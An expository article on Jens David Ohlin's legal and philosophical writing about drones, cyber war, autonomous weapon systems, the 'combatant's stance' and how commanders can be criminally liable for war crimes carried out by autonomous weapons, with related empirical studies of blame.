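# Jens David Ohlin on Autonomous Weapons, the Combatant's Stance and Criminal Responsibility

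## Ohlin's work on drones, cyber war and the law of new weapons

Jens David Ohlin is a philosopher and lawyer who writes on criminal law and the law of war. He received a doctorate from Columbia University in 2002 and a law degree there in 2005, and he has been dean of Cornell Law School since January 2021, after serving as its vice dean, according to his entry, *Jens David Ohlin*, in an online register of law deans. In "The Combatant's Stance", a 2016 article, he argues that soldiers must interpret a sophisticated autonomous weapon as if it had a mind, and that its commander can still be guilty of the war crimes it carries out. He returned to such weapons in a 2021 volume he co-edited. By 2016 he had already worked for several years on drone strikes and cyber attacks, two other forms of remote violence, and had met many of the same problems.

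### The weapons and the legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Lawyers call these rules *jus in bello*, as distinct from *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may use force, which include the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which a court can punish an individual. The prosecutor must prove both the forbidden act and the mental element (*mens rea*), the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent or knowledge. An officer who shells a school, honestly believing it is an ammunition depot, has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

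An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote and strengthen IHL, explains the mechanism in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and since updated. Sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. Software or a simpler device compares the reading with a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and triggers the strike if they match. The user therefore does not choose the particular object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know beforehand when or where it will happen. A remotely piloted drone is different because its pilot, who may be on another continent, picks a target and decides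 to fire at it. Being able to navigate by itself does not make a drone an AWS. The definition does not require artificial intelligence either, and on the ICRC's account it includes landmines, though Ohlin has far more sophisticated machines in mind.

Armies already use weapons of this kind, mostly with caution. They typically aim them only at objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC's examples include close-in systems that shoot down missiles, certain "loitering" munitions, which wait in the air for a target, and mines, which armies have used with much less restraint. The ICRC sees the limits loosening as armies bring AI into targeting, develop swarms, and use the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.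 It wants a treaty to ban any AWS whose effects its users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and any AWS for use against people.

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians. The machine cannot be put on trial, and the commander who activated it did not choose the bus and may not have known that the weapon might. Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does serious harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. The ICRC maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch, and that humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful because they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. This position identifies who has the duty, but it does not settle whether a prosecutor could prove the mental element against that person, and the ICRC put accountability for violations outside the scope of its paper.

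### Whom a state may kill by drone

Ohlin came to these problems through the American drone campaign against suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan. In *Targeting Co-Belligerents*, a chapter in the volume *Targeted Killings*, Ohlin (2011) assumed for the sake of argument that some such killings are lawful and asked whom a state may target and why.

Ohlin starts from the premise that terrorist threats to a state almost always come from organisations rather than individuals. He treats the Unabomber, who worked alone, as a rare exception. A state that justifies a killing as self-defence must show that the person killed was part of a threat, while a state that relies on the law of war must show that he fought for a party to an armed conflict. Both justifications require what Ohlin calls a linking principle, a ground for tying the individual to the group. He considers five: direct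 participation in hostilities, co-belligerency, membership, control, and complicity or conspiracy.

The direct participation standard comes from Article 51(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Ohlin complains that nobody really knows what that means. A civilian who fires at the enemy takes a direct part, and a seamstress who sews uniforms in a factory does not, but the status of a contractor who repairs a tank on the battlefield is unclear. In 2009 the ICRC proposed that the act must bring about the harm in one causal step, a test that excludes general recruitment and training. Ohlin doubts that directness is so simple, because the closeness of a causal connection and the directness of its route can vary independently. For example, someone who transports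 a weapon that will turn the battle contributes a great deal by an indirect route, while someone who carries a gun with no enemy in sight contributes almost nothing, even though the route is direct.

The other borrowed principles work less well. Co-belligerency comes from the law of neutrality, where a state gets the chance to declare itself neutral before anyone treats it as an enemy's ally. Terrorists get no such chance, and an American appeals court compared extending the doctrine to irregular forces with granting sovereignty to "a local chapter of the Freemasons". International courts use control to decide when a state is responsible for a militia's acts, but many regional groups adopted al-Qaeda's slogans without taking its orders. Complicity and conspiracy, which come from criminal law, would cover nearly everyone who helped. That breadth is tolerable in a courtroom, where the accused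 can contest the link before a neutral judge, but people a state targets get no such hearing. The chapter therefore concludes that concepts from criminal law, though they sound like the civil libertarian's choice, protect people less than the law of war does once a state uses them to pick targets.

Ohlin's own answer is "functional membership", under which a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organisation engaged in an armed conflict with the attacking state. The evidence of membership is his role in the organisation, above all whether he receives and carries out orders from its hierarchy. The test therefore depends partly on status and partly on conduct. It also prevents what Israel's Supreme Court called the revolving door, in which a fighter attacks at night and is a protected civilian again by morning. Under Ohlin's test, he regains protection only when the facts that made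 him a member have been absent for a sustained period.

Ohlin favours membership as a basis for targeting because it is public: everyone, including the wearer, can tell from a uniform who may be attacked. But orders inside a clandestine cell are secret, and he admits that functional membership is "far less public and transparent" than the formal kind. He replies that terrorism depends on publicity, so terrorists can't easily disown their cause. That seems true of the organisation, but much less obviously true of the courier or the bomb-maker, whose membership an analyst would have to infer from intelligence that no outsider can check.

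Craig Martin, another contributor to the volume, challenged the premise instead. In *Comment on Jens Ohlin's "Targeting Co-Belligerents"* (2012), part of a symposium on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, he asked what follows if the United States is not legally in an armed conflict with the group it is attacking. Police officers never shoot someone for being party to a conspiracy. Complicity and conspiracy are grounds for prosecution, and they look dangerous in Ohlin's analysis because he moved them from law enforcement to the battlefield. Martin is right about this. Ohlin's ranking of the five principles can still hold for wartime, but it does not show that the law of war protects suspects better than ordinary policing would.

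Ohlin (2013) draws the same distinction between war and policing in *The Duty to Capture*, an article on whether an attacker must try to take the target alive. He argues that the answer depends on which body of law applies. Under human rights law and the rules of policing, attackers have a cardinal duty to attempt capture before using lethal force, and targeted killings systematically violate it. Under the law of war, such a duty is "fundamentally inconsistent" with soldiers' licence to kill. A commentator at the national-security site Lawfare placed Ohlin's position close to that of four specialists who had defended the orthodox reading, Geoffrey Corn, Laurie Blank, Christopher Jenks and Eric Talbot Jensen.

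Their opponent was the legal scholar Ryan Goodman, who sought to locate the duty in the law of war itself. In *The Capture-Kill Debate*, a reply to Goodman, Ohlin (2013) reported that Goodman had unearthed documents from the treaty negotiations of 1973 and 1974 and concluded from them that attacking soldiers must use the least restrictive means of achieving their objective. If Goodman is right, it matters less which regime applies, because capture comes first under both. Greenawalt (2018), in *Targeted Capture*, also defended a wartime duty to use less restrictive means, basing it on the logic of the law of war rather than on human rights law. Ohlin and May (2016), in *The Duty to Capture*, a chapter of their book on necessity, found no such duty codified in *jus in bello*, but suggested that an attacker might have to stop once the enemy is so decimated that it no longer threatens anyone.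 That would limit how long a war could continue, but would do little to protect an individual targeted by a drone while the war goes on.

### Killing without being at risk

In his writing on targeted killing, Ohlin had described enemy soldiers as people who expose one another to a "reciprocal risk of killing". That phrase is hard to apply to drones, since the pilot runs no risk. Ohlin (2016) took up the problem in *Remoteness and Reciprocal Risk*, his chapter in Edward Elgar's *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, which he edited and which appeared in 2017. He treats drones, cyber-weapons and AWS as the latest products of a very old ambition to kill while exposing oneself to as little danger as possible. He asks whether these weapons break any historical norm in favour of reciprocal risk, or whether no such norm exists. His wording suggests doubt, since he calls the norm "putative" and the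 rupture "alleged and often assumed". The history he starts from gives grounds for that doubt, because if armies have always tried to strike from out of reach, the drone pilot continues a tradition.

Even so, Ohlin examines two familiar worries that remain. The first is political. Leaders who risk none of their own soldiers may use force cavalierly, which would remove a check on illegal wars. The second is about chivalry, and whether fighting honourably requires sharing danger with the enemy. The political worry looks more serious because it assumes only that casualties restrain governments and does not depend on any historical norm. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* describes a broad shift towards this way of fighting, in which Western states use air strikes, special forces and contractors while local forces do the killing and dying on the ground.

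Ohlin's collaborators Finkelstein and Govern (2015) raise a further objection in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the book on cyber war that the three of them edited. They observe that precision weapons have put combatants further apart but created new risks for civilians. Mistakes have been common, and people who live under drones report trauma and anxiety. On this view, the risk has moved from soldiers to bystanders, which is harder to defend than an unequal fight between combatants.

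### Causation in cyber war

*Cyberwar* (Ohlin, Govern and Finkelstein, 2015) grew out of a conference at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors ask when a cyber attack amounts to an act of war, what a proportionate response would be, and whether the laws of armed conflict apply in cyberspace. They disagree about nearly all of these questions. The philosopher Larry May denies that "cyberwar" is enough like war for the laws of war to apply, while James Cook thinks that just war theory covers it without revision. Their usual example is Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly released into the computers of Iran's nuclear site at Natanz. In *Book Review*, van der Spuy noted that contributors kept returning to the same three rather dated events (Stuxnet and the attacks on Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008), and wondered how feasible catastrophic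 cyberwar was.

Ohlin's chapter is about causation, a subject of which he says the law of war has been "blissfully ignorant" (quoted by van der Spuy). In *Cyber war and the question of causation*, a short account of the argument, Ohlin (2015) explains why this ignorance used to be harmless. If an air force drops a bomb on a village, it is clear what caused the deaths. With a cyber attack, the cause of the harm may well be unclear, and it affects important legal questions, including whether the operation counts as an armed attack that entitles the victim state to defend itself.

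CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a case study from NATO's cyber defence centre, contains an example of the difficulty, though it is not Ohlin's own. A cyber operation that touches only a computer system disables an electricity network, which cuts off power to a hospital, and patients in intensive care die. If the hospital had a backup generator that a negligent manager had let run out of fuel, the question is whether the attackers or the manager killed the patients. Criminal and civil courts have elaborate doctrines for such cases, many of them about whether another person's free act breaks the chain of causation. As Finkelstein and Govern read the chapter, the role of third parties is the greatest source of complexity, and IHL needs a better account of intervening voluntary acts before anyone can determine which cyber operations it permits.

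In the abstract of his chapter *Cyber-Causation*, Ohlin (2014) warns against copying those doctrines uncritically, for the same reason he rejected conspiracy as a test for drone targets. Domestic courts have months, witnesses and powers of investigation, but soldiers and governments have to judge the legality of an attack while it is happening. He borrows the criminal-law theorist George Fletcher's distinction between "subjective" criminality, which a court has to establish by looking into the facts and the offender's mind, and "manifest" criminality, which an observer can recognise from the outside. He thinks the law of cyber war should rely on the manifest kind, with rules that a reasonable third party could apply.

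Ohlin's stated aim is only to show that cyber attacks raise the issue and to set an agenda for scholars and states, and he does not supply the rules himself. Some states have since moved towards a test of foreseeability. CCDCOE lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among those that count foreseeable indirect effects, such as the hospital deaths, as part of the harm an operation causes. It is doubtful that this test meets Ohlin's demand, because an observer cannot say what an attacker should have foreseen without knowing how the grid fed the hospital and what the attacker knew about it. Those facts are hard to establish without a court. Researchers at the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore still list causation among the matters on which cyber law needs a suitable standard.

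This preference for manifest rules does not apply directly to the punishment of war criminals. Manifest rules are for people who must decide on the spot what they may do. Ohlin points out that international tribunals hear only the worst violations, and always after the event. A tribunal therefore has time to consider evidence of an officer's state of mind before it decides guilt.

### From the virus to the autonomous weapon

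Once released, the cyber weapon Stuxnet followed its programming with no human in the loop, and Finkelstein and Govern suggest that it can fruitfully be seen as a kind of autonomous weapon. Physical weapons with the same independence make each of Ohlin's earlier problems harder. A drone pilot is far from the danger but watches through a camera at the moment of killing, whereas the commander of an AWS may have activated it hours before and have no last chance to notice that the target is surrendering. That matters even to someone who rejects a duty to capture, because IHL forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC doubts that any general target profile can reliably distinguish them from lawful targets.

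The causal chain also grows longer and gains a new kind of link, running from designer to commander to machine and then through whatever the machine's sensors detect. Ohlin reports that, in the dispute over direct participation, Nils Melzer of the ICRC objected that a looser causal test would reach all the way back to the people who design and store weapons. Melzer thought so wide a test suitable for assigning criminal responsibility afterwards, but not for deciding in advance whom one may attack. That distinction could matter to the designers of an AWS. Legal scholars have begun to apply the causation debate explicitly to AI, as in Buchan's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, subtitled "intention and causation".

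In the hospital case the intervening act was a human being's. With an AWS, the last step before the harm is the machine's selection of a target. If that selection is a mechanical event, like the fall of a bomb, then the attack is entirely the commander's. The ICRC takes roughly this line. It holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make is lawful. It acknowledges, though, that others define an attack differently. If the selection is more like a choice, the commander begins to resemble someone who has sent another agent to do the killing, and lawyers have long had ways of convicting such people too. Ohlin asks how the soldiers facing such a weapon would have to think about it.

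## Why soldiers must treat an autonomous weapon as if it had a mind

A soldier who sees an enemy patrol halt at a crossroads wonders whether its members have seen him, whether they are waiting for someone, and what they will do if he fires. In "The Combatant's Stance", Ohlin argues that a soldier who faces a sophisticated autonomous weapon has to ask the same kinds of questions about what the machine knows and wants. Ohlin calls this approach the combatant's stance. The soldier ascribes mental states to an enemy, human or artificial, because he cannot otherwise understand its strategic behaviour on the battlefield.

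### The argument from interpretation

The argument is short:

1. A soldier in battle must anticipate what the enemy will do.
2. A sophisticated AWS behaves strategically, and nobody in battle can understand strategic behaviour without ascribing mental states, such as the aim of crossing a river or the belief that a building is empty.
3. Therefore, a soldier who faces a sophisticated AWS must ascribe mental states to it.

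The need to treat an autonomous weapon as if it had a mind is practical. A soldier who regards the weapon he faces as only circuitry breaks no rule of war, but he will have little idea where it is going next. The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which resembles a well-known idea in the philosophy of mind.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance relies on the assumption that it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock without opening it. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and expecting it to act on them. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, applied the idea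 to Deep Blue, the chess computer that had just played the world champion Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue worked out that it had time to take a stray pawn elsewhere on the board. Dennett remarks that Hsu, one of its designers, would never have dared consider such a move under that pressure. An opponent in Kasparov's position cannot predict such a machine from its wiring and has to ask what it is trying to achieve.

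The combatant's stance is in effect Dennett's intentional stance applied in combat. Dennett recommends the intentional stance wherever it is useful, but Ohlin makes the stronger claim that the soldier has no alternative. Dennett also holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from that stance, a controversial thesis about what minds are. Ohlin's argument does not need this thesis, because it concerns only what the soldier has to assume.

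The second premise does not hold for every autonomous weapon. A landmine goes off when something heavy enough presses on it, and a soldier who knows this gains nothing by adding that it "wants" to kill whoever steps there. A heat-seeking missile is a slightly better candidate for being treated as if it had a mind, because it turns when its target turns, and a pilot may well shout that it is after him. But he saves himself by releasing a flare, which works because the missile is designed to steer towards heat. Many of the autonomous weapons that armies already use react to a fixed trigger in much the same way, so Ohlin's argument does not cover them.

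Suppose that an armed ground vehicle advances on a platoon's left, draws fire and pulls back into a wood. Knowing that it has a heat sensor and a machine gun doesn't help the platoon's commander much. She needs to know whether it retreated because it is losing or because it wants her to follow. If she calls the advance a feint, she is already supposing that the machine meant her to believe something false, and so that it has an aim of its own and a view of her mind. The premise that soldiers must treat such a weapon as if it had a mind looks right here, at least for her.

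An engineer with the vehicle's code, its logs and a week to study them might explain the same manoeuvre from the design stance. A commander in battle needs the combatant's stance because she lacks that time and information. Her need is no evidence of what goes on inside the machine, and the stance can also mislead her. A human unit may fall back because it is frightened or short of ammunition, whereas a machine may do so because it has lost its satellite signal or misclassified a shadow as a wall. She will do best to attribute to the machine only what Dennett calls "skeletal versions of human beliefs and desires", and she will go badly wrong if she relies on it to feel fear or pity.

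### Aims, agency and blame

Ohlin claims that soldiers must treat an autonomous weapon as having aims, and he thinks such descriptions are unavoidable for them as well as useful. This claim is easily confused with two others, that the weapon is a rational agent and that it is to blame. Ohlin does raise the question whether autonomous weapons qualify as rational or moral agents. But his argument from interpretation is about how combatants have to approach these machines, and they would have to approach a machine that perfectly imitated strategy in the same way. He leaves open whether the machine is a culpable agent, because he thinks its commander can be liable either way.

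Dennett, who is more willing to attribute minds to machines, also stops short of blaming them. He asks whether Deep Blue's beliefs and desires would satisfy the criminal law's mens rea requirement, and answers, "Not quite". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further, arguing that future robots could form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values, learn from experience, and so display choice and intentional action. That would be an argument for real agency, but it depends on what the robot's internal states would be like, which a soldier in combat cannot observe.

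Several critics of talk about machine minds are objecting to these larger claims. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reports that Tim McFarland, who wrote a book on AWS and the law of armed conflict, argues that AWS do not differ from other weapons in any legally relevant way, and that anthropomorphising them is a technical as well as a legal error. In 2019, a UN group of governmental experts affirmed guiding principles that contain a similar warning. Spadaro agrees, and quotes the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who holds that weapons and human beings are not on one sliding scale. A combatant is a subject with legal obligations, while a weapon is an object. Spadaro uses this distinction to argue that a commander is not the machine's superior officer.

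Ohlin can accept the legal part of this. A soldier may ascribe a plan to a machine without supposing that it has duties under the Geneva Conventions. The charge of technical error is harder to answer, because a soldier who thinks of the weapon as a robot infantryman will make bad predictions about it. Crootof (2018), in an article on the limits of such analogies, points out that military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality. Spadaro adds that AWS have neither. The combatant's stance withstands the objection only if soldiers ascribe aims and information to the machine but not the rest of human psychology.

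Another objection is that present-day machines lack the capacities that moral agency requires, such as the ability to reflect on one's own reasons. For example, nobody can sensibly expect the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry tested in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, to do the right thing or to bear the blame when it does wrong. The objection shows that machines of this kind can't be blamed, but it doesn't undermine Ohlin's argument, because a machine could outmanoeuvre a platoon without being able to reflect on anything.

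The word "combatant" is more contentious. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace much of the moral aversion to AWS to a "martial contract" between human combatants. They argue that because a machine cannot understand the value of a life, it cannot be a fellow combatant, and using it disrespects the people it targets. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow writes that the strongest version of the complaint about disrespect depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the complaint rests on conventions about what respect requires. A soldier who adopts the combatant's stance will probably see the robot as the killer. But he adopts the stance to survive, which does not show that the robot is the killer, so the stance gives no independent support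 to the strongest version of the complaint.

In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, an essay for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, Michael Robillard (2025) argues that an AWS either is a genuine decision-maker or is not, with nothing in between. If it is, it bears responsibility for its own targeting and would have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern. If it is not, responsibility falls on those who design, deploy and use it. Robillard is sure that it is not. He thinks that terms such as "quasi-agents" and "fully autonomous" tempt designers and commanders to believe themselves "off the hook", when they should show the diligence we expect of doctors and lawyers.

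Ohlin's stance is for the soldier who faces the machine and has to predict it, whereas Robillard addresses people who ought to know how it works. But one army contains both groups, and habits of speech spread between them. Robillard offers no evidence that the vocabulary makes anyone careless, though the worry is plausible. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) cites earlier work arguing that people who depend on computers for their decisions can feel less responsible for the results. A sensible army would use the combatant's stance only for the enemy's machines and describe its own in engineering terms.

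### The 2021 volume

Ohlin later co-edited *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press, 2021) with Jai Galliott, who directed a group on values in defence technology at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University. The book's stated aim is to "return some balance to the debate", on the grounds that the public has had "a heavily one-sided view of Killer Robots" and needs to get beyond the Terminator and HAL 9000. The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* similarly complains that reports from the UN talks discuss the risks of autonomous weapons in detail but barely mention possible benefits such as greater accuracy.

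The book's seventeen chapters fall into four parts: "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", "Humans, Robots & Values", "The Rationality of Automaticity" and "Developing Meaningful Human Control". No part is devoted to the case against these weapons, and Galliott and MacIntosh wrote or co-wrote three of the four chapters in the first part. The editors evidently meant the book to counterbalance arguments against autonomous weapons.

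Even so, the contributors disagree. MacIntosh gives a moral defence of using AWS in war and peace, while Armin Krishnan compares them to bioweapons because they may be uncontrollable, and proposes enforced transparency. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether a machine that enters hostilities without human oversight could satisfy the principles that govern going to war. He thinks this question has received too little attention compared with the question of how machines fight. McFarland, the critic of anthropomorphism, and Galliott challenge the "meaningful human control" argument against killer robots in their chapter.

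### Resenting a machine

Ohlin's chapter, *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*, moves from how people interpret such machines to how they feel about them. He draws on *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 essay in which the British philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses to the good or ill will that people show one another, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Strawson contrasted these responses with the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as something to manage, treat or avoid, as a doctor may see a patient in the grip of a delusion. He thought people can take this attitude for a while but could not live that way with everyone.

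Ohlin applies this to weapons, arguing that as AWS behave in more complex ways, soldiers and policymakers may find it harder to view them dispassionately, and people may be unable to entirely give up reactive attitudes towards them. Enemy fighters and civilians may respond to an AWS with gratitude or resentment, as if it were a free agent, although in Ohlin's view it is a sophisticated but ultimately deterministic actor. This connects to the 2016 article, because a person who has to read a machine's behaviour as purposeful will tend to perceive an agent there and have feelings towards it. But unlike the 2016 argument, which is about what soldiers need to do, this one is a prediction about what people will feel, so it needs psychological evidence.

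Strawson's essay gives little support to the contrast between deterministic machines and free agents. He argued that resentment and gratitude would survive even if determinism were true of human beings. On his account, people are exempt from resentment when they are incapable of ordinary human relationships, as small children are. A follower of Strawson therefore cannot argue from determinism alone that resenting an AWS is a mistake. The better reason is that the machine has no good or ill will toward its victims.

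Ohlin draws a practical conclusion about counterinsurgency, where an army fights among people whose support it needs. Defenders of AWS often say the machines would reduce collateral damage in such operations. Ohlin replies that detached, calculated decision-making might not soften the local population's reaction, that some resentment of lethal force is inevitable, and that deploying an AWS is an unreliable way to reduce it. This seems right even if people don't resent the machine itself, since a family that has lost a child may direct all its anger at the army that sent the weapon.

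### Whether people blame machines

Scheutz and Malle's chapter in the same volume, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, provides some relevant evidence. For an early draft, they recruited 199 people online and gave them a variant of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. The only way to save them is to send it down a side rail, where it will hit and kill a miner working alone, and slow down as a result. Each participant read about either a repairman or an advanced repair robot at the switch, who either diverted the train or did not. Participants then judged whether the decision was morally wrong and rated the agent's blame from 0 to 100.

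Thirty-six percent of people who read that the agent had diverted the train called the decision wrong, compared with 16% of those who read that it had not. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for leaving it alone. It made no difference whether the agent was a man or a robot. An earlier experiment by Malle, Scheutz and others, in which the single death was a side effect of the rescue rather than the means to it, had found a difference. People blamed the human far more for acting (60) than for not acting (12), while the gap was smaller for the robot (40 and 29). Scheutz and Malle suspected that ambiguous wording might explain the change in results.

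In both experiments, people assigned a robot more than a little blame. But the survey asked how much blame the robot deserved, which encourages answers above zero, and the robot was not a weapon. The participants were also reading about strangers, so they had no injury of their own to resent.

Malle and Scheutz (2021), summarising a wider body of research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, conclude that many people judge artificial agents morally and, when asked what an agent should do, hold them to the same norms as humans. But people judge the two differently once they learn what the agent did. They can imagine being the human and so accept justifications for his action, but they cannot imagine the machine's experience. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, a study of a lethal strike dilemma, add that people less readily see artificial agents as embedded in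 social structures, and so explain and justify their actions differently. If villagers think this way, they might make some allowance for a frightened conscript and none for an AWS, which would strengthen Ohlin's doubts about counterinsurgency.

The Dutch research, by Verdiesen and colleagues, used a scenario closer to war. A drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul attacks an approaching vehicle, killing the four people inside and five children playing near the road. In one version a human operated the drone, in another the drone was autonomous, and the third had an autonomous drone that "independently deliberates between a series of options". Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements such as "The drone is to blame for the action". The researchers surveyed 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military, and separately surveyed 294 civilians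 recruited online.

The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more (23 on average) than the autonomous drone (15) or the deliberating one (18). The civilians blamed the autonomous drones more than the human-operated one. Verdiesen and colleagues found the staff's answers surprising. One possible explanation is that people who work with drones took "the drone" to include its pilot. The staff gave all three drones low scores on average, so they mostly rejected the idea that the drone was to blame. The samples were not representative (227 of the 239 staff were men), and the researchers call the study exploratory and caution against comparing the two groups directly.

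Spadaro cites a longer study in which Verdiesen found that the ministry's personnel attribute more agency to an AWS than to a human-operated drone. Together, the two results suggest that defence staff can see a machine as more of an agent and still blame it less. Ohlin's argument depends on people separating agency from blame in this way, which seems easier for defence staff than for the civilians, who blamed the machine more when it was more independent.

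It is less clear whether anyone can learn to make that separation. Malle, in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, describes anthropomorphism as a selective inference triggered by particular cues, rather than an automatic one. Designers could therefore leave out a face or a voice, but removing purposeful movement would mean giving up the strategic behaviour that makes the weapon useful. An opposing soldier has to watch that movement closely to survive.

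## How a commander can be guilty of a war crime carried out by a machine

Ohlin argues that a court can and should hold a military commander responsible for perpetrating a war crime through an autonomous weapon, whatever kind of thing the weapon is. He would therefore not excuse a commander who said that the machine chose the target, even if people came to see the machine as an agent. A perpetrator, or principal, commits the crime, whereas an accessory helps or encourages someone else to commit it. Ohlin considers the commander a perpetrator rather than the machine's accomplice.

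### Instrument or agent

The claim takes the form of a dilemma:

1. If the machine is a mere instrument, the commander acts with it, as a gunner acts with a gun.
2. If the machine is an agent, the commander commits the crime through it, as a man does who tricks a child into planting a bomb.
3. Either way, the commander is the perpetrator.

Crootof finds that some people describe AWS as more independent versions of existing weapons, while others describe them as humanoid robotic soldiers. If Ohlin is right, the commander's guilt doesn't depend on which description is correct, so a court could convict her without deciding what the machine is.

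MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, reads Ohlin as saying that the law can already assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because it already holds the "master-minds of systems" accountable, whether the systems consist of agents or of mere instruments. MacIntosh is sympathetic to this view. He thinks that sending a robot into battle is ethically much like sending a soldier who may be more or less obedient or morally discerning. In both cases we deputise an agent that we do not directly control, and law and morality have long regulated such arrangements. His summary captures the structure of Ohlin's argument well, but the word "master-minds" obscures a difficulty. A mastermind plans what the system will do, but most writers on AWS worry about the commander whose weapon does something he did not plan.

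### From the concentration camp to the literal machine

Ohlin finds the framework for this liability in the Nuremberg trials of leading Nazis and in later tribunals. He says these courts had to decide how a defendant could be responsible for allowing a "machine", such as a concentration camp, to commit an international crime. The machine was a metaphor for an organisation of guards, clerks and drivers, in which the defendant was a cog. With an autonomous weapon system, Ohlin says, the law must deal with a literal machine.

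Ohlin explained in *The Co-Perpetrator Model of Joint Criminal Enterprise* (2008) why the precedent needs careful handling. It was very hard to prove what each person had done inside so large an apparatus. The Nuremberg judges avoided this problem by declaring the SS and the Gestapo criminal organisations, which made membership itself a ground for guilt, although the mass trials for membership never took place. Legal scholars who think that guilt must be personal now regard that approach with suspicion. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia drew on earlier war crimes trials to establish joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which everyone who takes part in a common criminal plan commits the resulting crimes. Ohlin objected that it made minor participants as guilty as those who devised the plan, when a person's liability ought to match his own culpability.

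Ohlin preferred the trial judges' approach to Milomir Stakić, the wartime mayor of Prijedor in Bosnia. Stakić had worked with the army and police to drive non-Serbs out of the municipality, and three prison camps were set up as part of that campaign. The judges called him a co-perpetrator, meaning someone who shares control of a crime that would fail without him. The appeals judges rejected this reasoning, but Ohlin defended it because it separated the people who organised the camps from those who merely served in them. An officer who decides to launch an autonomous weapon resembles the organiser, so the better strand of the Nuremberg tradition does seem to cover her.

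In one respect, a literal machine makes the prosecutor's task easier. A leader could argue that a camp guard, who could have refused an order, killed of his own free will, but an AWS contains no such person. However, the camps did what their organisers wanted, whereas an AWS that hits the wrong target has not done what its commander planned. Nuremberg is therefore a good precedent for convicting an officer who uses a machine to massacre civilians, but a poor one for convicting an officer whose machine hits the wrong target.

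### Committing a crime through another person

The modern rule is in Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under it, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with someone else, or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The last form is called perpetration through another, or indirect perpetration. In the simplest case, the other person is an innocent agent. If a doctor fills a syringe with poison and an unsuspecting nurse injects it, the doctor is the murderer. The provision's closing words extend this to cases in which the nurse knew. They also resemble Ohlin's thesis that the commander's guilt does not depend on whether the machine is guilty too.

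It is harder to see how anyone can commit a crime through a person who acts freely and knows what he is doing. The German lawyer Claus Roxin proposed an answer in 1963 with his theory of control over an organisation. The men who killed for the Nazi regime were fully responsible, but the "perpetrator behind the desk" could be as confident of the result as if he had controlled a single person who was not responsible for his actions. This was because his organisation operated outside the law and its members were interchangeable, so if one man refused an order to shoot, another would take his place. In 1994 German judges used the theory to hold three senior East German officials liable as indirect perpetrators for the killing of refugees by border guards.

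The ICC took up the theory in its case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, whom prosecutors accused of planning a 2003 attack by their militias on Bogoro, a village in eastern Congo. In 2008 the pre-trial judges sent the case to trial, partly on the basis that the two men controlled organisations whose members obeyed almost automatically. The trial judges convicted neither man on that basis, acquitting Ngudjolo in 2012 and finding Katanga guilty only as an accessory in 2014.

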